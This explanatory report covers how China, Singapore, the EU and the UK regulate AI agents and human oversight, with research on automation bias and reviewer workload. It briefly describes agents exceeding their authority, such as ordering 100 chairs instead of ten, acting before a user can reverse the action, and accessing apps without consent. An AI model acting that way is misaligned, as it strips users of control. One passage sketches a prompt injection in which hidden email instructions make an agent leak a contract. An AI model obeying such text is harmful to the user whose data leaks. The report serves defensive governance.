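On 8 May 2026 three Chinese authorities, including the Cyberspace Administration, issued "Implementation Opinions" on agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that they define agents as systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. Item 6, which Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* gives in English translation, distinguishes three tiers:

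- decisions that only the user may take
- decisions that need the user's authorisation
- decisions that the agent may take by itself

Users must be able to find out about the agent's own decisions and have the final say over them, and the agent may not exceed its authorisation.

The Opinions are a policy document, and item 6 does not list which actions belong in each tier. For sensitive sectors, regulators decide which uses to allow and may require registration, testing and recalls. Office work counts as lower-risk, and the authorities intend to leave it mostly to self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. An employer therefore has to sort the actions itself. The table shows one way to sort them for the office manager's agent.

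| Action | Tier | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Read her calendar | Agent decides | Colleagues' private appointments may appear in it |
| Search her email for a contract | Agent decides | Access to the whole mailbox may need its own authorisation |
| Draft a reply without sending it | Agent decides | Little, while the draft stays private |
| Save a report in a shared folder | Agent decides | It may overwrite a colleague's version |
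| Move an internal meeting | Agent decides | An important meeting may need her authorisation |
| Email a customer | Authorisation | Whether she must approve each message or only the type |
| Delete old files | Authorisation | A deletion she can reverse may need none |
| Reject a job applicant | Only the user | The tiers do not protect the applicant |
| Renew a software contract for two years | Only the user | Some contracts renew themselves if nobody acts |
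| Pay a supplier's invoice | Authorisation | Whether a standing rule is enough |

The right to a final say is hard to apply to the agent's own decisions, because the agent may act before the user hears about it. The right is then useful only if the user can reverse the action. That is a good reason to move every irreversible action, even one as small as emailing a customer, up to at least the second tier.

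Item 6 also assumes a single user, while an office has several people with different powers. If the manager may not sign a two-year contract herself, her approval should not let the agent sign it either. The tiers protect the user but not the people her decisions affect. For the job applicant, the relevant law is data-protection law on automated decisions, including the applicant's right under Chinese law to refuse one.

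Sorting actions one by one can also miss dangers that arise from combining them. An agent that is allowed to read all the manager's email and write to outsiders could leak a confidential contract if an incoming message contained hidden instructions. Reading the contract and writing to a customer may each be in the right tier, so the organisation has to check combinations of permissions as well.

#### Paying the invoice

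China's payments industry has made more detailed rules for the last action in the table. 第一财经's *防范AI支付风险，智能体支付应用自律公约落地* (2026), a Chinese business news report, describes a convention that the Payment and Clearing Association of China issued on 24 August 2026. It applies to the association's members, such as banks and payment companies. The report also outlines three stages of payment by agents:

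| Stage | How the agent could pay the invoice |
|---|---|
| The agent assists | It fills in the payment, and the manager confirms it |
| The agent pays under preset conditions | It pays regular suppliers up to 5,000 yuan if the invoice matches an order |
| The agent pays under broad conditions | It pays whatever it considers necessary to keep the office running |

The examples are illustrative. Before members offer the public a service at either of the last two stages, they must notify the association, test the service, and provide human support and a fallback. They must manage risk with measures such as transaction limits, and they are responsible for the safety of customers' money. According to Xinhua, they must also give customers a convenient way to switch the service off. One analyst told 第一财经 that most current services only assist.

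A preset rule falls between two of the government's tiers. The manager authorised the rule, but the agent decides whether a particular invoice meets it. The main risk is a change that the rule doesn't mention. Fraudsters often send a genuine-looking invoice with new bank details, and an agent that checks only the supplier's name and the amount would pay it. The rule should therefore require the agent to refer any change of bank details to a person, who can telephone the supplier.

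Other Chinese texts keep the same general wording. The Singapore newspaper report *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (联合早报, 2026) describes a pact that 20 organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, announced on 4 November. The pact promises users final control over "important matters" and automatic cut-offs for abnormal behaviour. If each company decides for itself what is important, the same action may need approval on one phone but not on another.

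### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data from the start, and define checkpoints where a person must approve the agent's actions, especially high-stakes or irreversible ones. It also recommends testing agents, monitoring them after launch and training the people who use them. *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见- Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026), a University of Hong Kong note, contrasts Singapore's bottom-up approach with China's top-down one, which sets priorities for 19 areas of use.

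The framework recommends that organisations check regularly whether human oversight works. This is more useful than an undefined tier, because a company could test its reviewers by planting a harmless fake request among the real ones, as in Anthropic's experiment, and seeing whether they notice it. But the framework is voluntary, so companies do not have to run such a test or act on a bad result.

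### Who is bound by an agent's purchase

Neither American nor EU law treats a software agent as a person who can make a contract or owe money, so the user is the party to the contract. Nearly all American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which programs can form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did. A federal law of 2000 similarly protects such contracts if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The EU has no special rule for agents, so national contract law applies. In 2012 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held, in a case about an airline's booking system, that a computer's declaration counts as a declaration by the person or company using it.

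Legislators and courts developed these rules for programs that followed fixed instructions. Suppose the manager asks for ten chairs and her agent orders 100. The American uniform act lets an individual undo a mistake she made while dealing with a seller's program if the program gave her no chance to correct it. The act does not clearly cover a mistake by her own program, so she would probably have to pay unless the seller knew or should have known that the order was wrong. In the EU, consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, but companies have no such right.

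A model law on automated contracting, which a UN commission adopted in 2024 for countries to copy, includes an optional rule for unexpected orders. The seller may not rely on an order if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew or should have known this. Even this rule might not help a firm with 200 employees whose agent unexpectedly ordered 100 chairs, because the order would look normal to the seller.

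Before most online payments, EU payment law requires the bank to verify the payer's identity in two ways and tie the approval to the exact amount and payee. An agent's purchase can therefore trigger a request on the user's phone, although some payments, such as small ones, may be exempt. In the United States, someone who gives another person her card or login is generally liable for that person's transfers from her consumer account until she tells the bank to stop them. It is unsettled whether this also applies when she gives her login to software.

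The user's permission may not be enough if a website objects to agents. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose browser agent shopped on Amazon for customers, arguing that the agent accessed their accounts without Amazon's authorisation. China's industry ministry addressed this issue in a notice of 6 November 2026. According to the technology news site IT之家, app stores must get developers to declare whether agents may use their apps, and agents may not forcibly access an app without that consent.

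A seller usually cannot see the limits a company has set inside its agent, so an order that exceeds them will often still bind the company. A limit on the payment card stops the payment but does not cancel the debt. A company can also prevent the debt by agreeing with its regular suppliers that orders above a certain amount are valid only after a named employee confirms them.

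## Whether the person in charge can exercise control

Many safeguards work only if a person notices that something is wrong and acts on it, unlike a spending limit on an agent's payment card, which works even when nobody is watching. Laws increasingly require organisations to appoint such a person. The EU AI Act has the most detailed rules. Article 14 covers the provider of a high-risk system, and Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses it. High-risk systems include software for hiring, credit scoring and policing, as well as safety components of products such as medical devices.

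### What the AI Act requires

The provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that the overseers must be able to do.

| The overseer must be able to | A recruiter using a tool that ranks applicants |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | She knows that it reads foreign degrees badly, and notices when it ranks all of them last |
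| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that a low score can put her off a good applicant |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 60 is not a 60 per cent chance of success |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can invite someone the tool rejected |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She can pause the tool without releasing the rejections in its queue |

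Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must then assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to believe that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

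These rules describe the abilities the recruiter needs but don't require particular results, such as catching a minimum share of errors. A warning in the manual might be enough to keep her "aware" of automation bias. Neither article mentions time or caseload, but a regulator could reasonably treat enough time as part of the "necessary support", since training is of little use to someone who has no time to open the files.

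Under an extra rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Recital 73, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows them to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system.

How much the second person helps depends on whether they judge independently. If each reviewer catches 40 per cent of false matches and neither knows the other's answer, together they catch 1 − 0.6², or 64 per cent, but if the second follows the first, they still catch only 40 per cent. Larger groups can also add little if their members make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a panel of nine AI models whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

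The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, and these are the fields where a false match can do the most harm. Under Article 26, police who search recordings for a suspect still generally need authorisation from a court or similar authority, at the latest within 48 hours, and may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the match.

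### New dates and an unfinished standard

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| System | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
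| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older systems | Only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date |

A bank that installs a scoring system in November 2027 may therefore never have to comply with Article 14, as long as nobody changes the design much. Equivalent requirements for AI in machinery are due under the machinery regulation by 2 August 2028. Lewis Silkin (2026), a British law firm, notes that the regulation also softened the general duty to make staff competent in using AI, but did not change the stricter requirement for overseers in Article 26.

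*Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a 2026 paper on penalty clauses, argues that until late 2027 only contracts, if anything, will determine whether a human fallback is real. This overstates the legal gap for decisions about individuals, because Article 22 of the GDPR already makes it legally risky for human review to be a mere formality. The gap is wider for systems that make no decisions about individuals, such as software that helps to run a power grid.

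The standard meant to turn Article 14 into testable requirements is still a draft. DIN, Germany's standards body, published it as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026, and the public could comment until 7 October. Its table of contents includes the time available to react, overload of the overseer, tests for automation bias, the transition to a safe state, and the independence of people who review biometric matches. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, can skip the final vote on AI standards if the comment stage goes well, according to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They would then address the comments only in the next version, so early users may work with known faults.

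Once the EU cites a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. The first such standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers quality management, so following it doesn't give providers a presumption that they meet the oversight requirements. Meanwhile, they can consult the *Human oversight guideline* from Spain's AI agency, AESIA, which goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph.

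### How often reviewers catch wrong outputs

Researchers usually measure automation bias by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggested ratings. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

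| Radiologists | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. A hospital would be unlikely to buy a system that is wrong in 30 per cent of cases, so the figures do not apply directly to hospital practice. Doctors with real patients may take more care, but they would also see fewer system errors and might be less likely to expect them.

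Other experiments found similar weaknesses. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that peer reviewers, who have no machine to defer to, found only a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in manuscripts, and that training helped little. The testers in Anthropic's approval experiment did worse, refusing only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports that, in a crossover study of 40 clinicians looking for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI help. The percentage doesn't show how many errors there were.

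Wrong AI advice can make people's decisions worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice raised the chances of a correct decision about tenfold, while wrong advice made them less accurate than people without AI.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarises an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct a wrong AI label if the correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. An interface that requires one click to agree but a written explanation to disagree therefore probably weakens the review, even though the explanation is useful to an auditor.

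Some people make the opposite error and reject correct advice from an AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared samples from the US Military Academy at West Point and the general public on an identification task. The rate of automation bias, meaning a switch to the AI's wrong answer, was 9.0 per cent in one sample and 3.9 per cent in the other. In both samples, people rejected correct advice more often than they switched to a wrong answer. Training reviewers only to distrust the machine may therefore make their decisions worse.

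#### Explanations

Showing the reviewer why the AI reached its answer has had mixed results. Research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* found that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes make people trust wrong recommendations more. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested two kinds of help on roughly 95 participants, some of them tutors and the rest recruited online. Written reasoning made participants follow wrong suggestions significantly more often, while highlighting the relevant passages had no clear effect. When given only written reasoning, tutors did not resist errors significantly better than the online recruits.

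A plausible cause is that written reasons are persuasive. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) warns that a fluent but incorrect rationale can hide an error, and recommends choosing support that suits the task. Sometimes a list of the possible answers with their probabilities may help more than a rationale. Explanations can also help with a narrower aim. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found, in an experiment on parole, that explanations about fairness made people's decisions fairer. It is safest to assume that an explanation helps if the reviewer can quickly check it against the file, and otherwise mostly makes the reviewer more confident.

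#### Time pressure

Studies disagree about whether time pressure makes automation bias worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, concludes from these mixed results that the effect may depend on the task and its context. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, suggests this is because people under time pressure tend to stick to whatever came first. If they see the AI's recommendation first, they stay with it, and if they have already formed their own view, they change it less often than people with more time.

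A reviewer who records her own judgement before seeing the AI's output is therefore better protected, but this takes longer. One study that the paper cites found that showing the AI's answer first led to faster decisions with similar accuracy, so that order may be better in an emergency.

An organisation also cannot rely on people to be careful just because a case is important. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake took longer and, if anything, tended to follow wrong advice more often.

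### What the UK regulator found

On 31 March 2026 the ICO reported on talks with more than 30 employers about automated recruitment, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Most employers believed their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager reviewed the scores and clicked to select candidates. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that in practice they were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

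In a typical case, the software marks each applicant green, amber or red. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but he concentrates on the greens, reads some ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though he clicked on each one. Two applicants in the same process can therefore have different legal positions, because the one marked red was rejected without what the ICO counts as a human decision.

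The ICO's *Key findings* describes a company that received about 10,000 applications for 100 posts. Spending five minutes on each would take one recruiter 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks, and use up most of the time the software was meant to save. The ICO lets employers choose between reviewing every candidate properly and applying the safeguards for automated decisions. For many large employers, applying the safeguards will be more realistic and more honest.

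Organisations' own reports are more favourable. In a government survey cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67 per cent said they checked significantly, and 2 per cent reported no oversight. The employers in the ICO's recruitment study would presumably have given similar answers.

### A reviewer with 600 cases a day

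Suppose a benefits office gives one reviewer 600 automated decisions in an eight-hour day. Without breaks, she has 48 seconds for each case. If 5 per cent of the decisions are wrong, that is 30 errors a day. If she catches 40 per cent of them, she corrects 12 and misses 18. Over 250 working days, 4,500 people receive a wrong decision that she has approved.

The calculation assumes that she never changes a correct decision. If she overturns more than 12 of the 570 correct decisions each day, or about 2.1 per cent, the review creates more errors than it removes. The West Point study found that people rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice, so the office should measure both rates.

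She could instead spend her day on the 150 riskiest cases, with 3 minutes 12 seconds for each. If 21 of the 30 errors were among them and she caught 70 per cent of those, about 15 errors would remain. The improvement depends on choosing the right cases, because a random 150 would contain only seven or eight errors. The other 450 people would receive solely automated decisions, which need a legal basis in the EU and safeguards in the UK.

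Improving the software may do more. A system that is wrong in 3 per cent of cases leaves 18 errors a day without a reviewer, as many as the 5 per cent system leaves with one.

### One person for many systems

For people who supervise machines that run continuously, robotics researchers estimate the workload with a number called fan-out, the most systems one person can handle:

fan-out = (time a system can be left alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

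If a delivery robot can drive alone for nine minutes and each intervention takes one minute, the fan-out is 10, because the operator can help nine other robots while the first one drives.

This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the robots ask for help one after another. If calls come at random and interventions vary in length, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of about two minutes with ten robots, and two or three are standing still at any moment. With five robots the wait falls to about half a minute. Cars that need help for 2 to 4 per cent of their driving time would give a fan-out of 25 to 50, but the robotaxi company Cruise employed one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars.

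The intervention time must also include the time to understand each robot's situation. If that takes another minute, fan-out falls from 10 to 5.5. The formula fails when all the systems call for help at once, as Waymo's cars did during a power cut. It also counts only the problems that the systems report. A robot that drives down the wrong street without detecting the error does not call for help, and an operator busy with nine others is unlikely to notice it.

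### Green's and Elish's criticisms

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people cannot do what the policies expect of them, because they neither reliably spot an algorithm's errors nor improve its decisions. He argues that the requirement therefore does harm, because it makes a flawed system look acceptable and lets the agency and the vendor pass responsibility to the employee at the end of the process.

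Part of his evidence comes from an experiment he ran with Yiling Chen in 2019, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises. Participants read the files of defendants awaiting trial, some with an algorithm's risk score and some without. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity. Real judges may behave differently. A 2018 study by Megan Stevenson found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool at first, then gradually returned to their old habits.

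Green concludes that an agency should first justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review. The AI Act avoids part of his criticism because it has separate requirements on accuracy, data and risk management, and Article 14 requires oversight aimed particularly at the risks that remain after these. But providers and deployers can probably comply without measuring how many errors their overseers catch, which is the evidence Green wants.

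Madeleine Clare Elish calls the blame that Green describes a "moral crumple zone". One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They received much of the blame, although years of automated flying had given them little practice in the situation they suddenly had to handle.

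In Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software kept misclassifying her. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The employee in the driver's seat pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, because investigators found that she had been watching a television programme on her phone. But they also criticised Uber for doing too little to supervise its operators or counter the complacency that predictably comes from hours behind the wheel of a car that drives itself.

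The AI Act places its duties on the organisation, so an individual overseer doesn't face its fines, but the Act doesn't stop her employer from disciplining her for a missed error. A company can reduce this risk by stating in its procedures that she may refuse or return cases when her caseload leaves no time to read them, and by investigating the caseload before investigating her when an error occurs.

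### Replies to the criticisms

#### Improve the reviewer's work

Defenders of oversight can answer that most failed reviews were badly organised. According to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study, overseers need knowledge of the system, the power to change something, the ability to stay attentive, and a reason to care. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly treats oversight as a problem of organisational design before screen design.

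Some evidence supports selecting experienced overseers, since experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than less experienced ones. There is less evidence for training. Checking a sample of the AI's decisions can help if reviewers choose the sample well. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most people asked to oversee an AI that graded student tests began by regrading every test themselves. Some then proposed checking only the tests where errors were likely or serious, such as those with zero or full marks, unusual answers, or narrowly failing grades.

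A reviewer who cannot stop anything gains nothing by checking. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) reports that human oversight made AI-assisted social science reliable in a test of 280 research runs. The person in charge could refuse publication, and the study counted a refusal over a design flaw as a success. That is the right measure of whether oversight stops bad work, though a benefits office also has to count the good decisions that oversight delays.

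These improvements may not keep pace with better software. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people come to trust accurate systems and then detect fewer of their failures. If the benefits software were wrong in 0.5 per cent of cases, the reviewer would have to find three errors among 600 cases each day.

#### Test the oversight first

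*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a research seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, replies to the critics that oversight works when people can detect the errors, the particular overseer is able to detect them, and the available interventions have an effect. Organisations should evaluate all three conditions, along with the new errors that overseers introduce.

The office can test the reviewer by planting known errors among her cases. If she catches 40 out of 100, the office can be about 95 per cent confident that her true rate is between 30 and 50 per cent. With only 20 planted errors and the same catch rate, the range would be roughly 20 to 60 per cent. Planted cases must not affect real people, and she should know that they exist but not which ones they are. Airport security has long done this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of bags. Planting errors also makes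 errors less rare, which counters the loss of vigilance that occurs when a system is accurate.

Testing answers Green's first argument and much of his second, since an agency that knows its reviewers catch 40 per cent of errors can no longer present the review as a guarantee. But someone has to decide what rate is good enough, and Article 14 does not set one.

#### Replace review with a performance standard

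A regulator could instead set a maximum error rate for the whole process, independently check that the process meets it, and let the organisation decide whether to use reviewers. In the benefits example, the system with a 3 per cent error rate would meet a limit of 18 errors per 600 cases without a reviewer. The new UN rules on automated driving take a related approach, requiring a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful driver.

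This works where someone can establish the right answer, as with a knee ligament that a surgeon later sees. It works badly for hardship cases in which two conscientious officials could disagree. The system can also be much worse for some groups than its average suggests, so the standard has to set limits for each group. Nor does it help people who object to a machine deciding at all. These cases still need a reviewer, but the organisation should give her far fewer than 600 cases a day.

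### Signs that review is nominal

An override rate near zero is the best-known sign that a reviewer is not exercising control, but it may also mean that the system is very accurate. The organisation therefore needs an independent estimate of the error rate, for instance from a careful second review of a random sample. If that sample shows a 5 per cent error rate, a reviewer who handles 600 cases a day and changes two is catching at most 2 of about 30 errors.

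Review times are easier to interpret. Adults read about 240 words a minute, so they can read about 190 words in 48 seconds. If a typical file has 1,000 words, nobody can have read it in that time. Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per refusal was enough to read about five words. Averages can mislead here too, because one long review can hide fifty instant ones, so an auditor should look at the shortest times.

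Several other patterns deserve an investigation:

- Reviewers open the files of high-scoring applicants but not those of the people they reject.
- Approvals arrive in batches, or speed up before a deadline.
- The override rate stays the same after the software changes or its accuracy drops.
- Disagreeing takes a form or a manager's consent, while agreeing takes one click.
- Managers regularly reverse the overrides, or count them against the reviewer.

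The logs that Article 26 requires may not show when the reviewer opened each file, what she looked at, or what she changed, because they contain only what the AI system records automatically, and she may be reading the file in another program. The organisation has to record these details separately.
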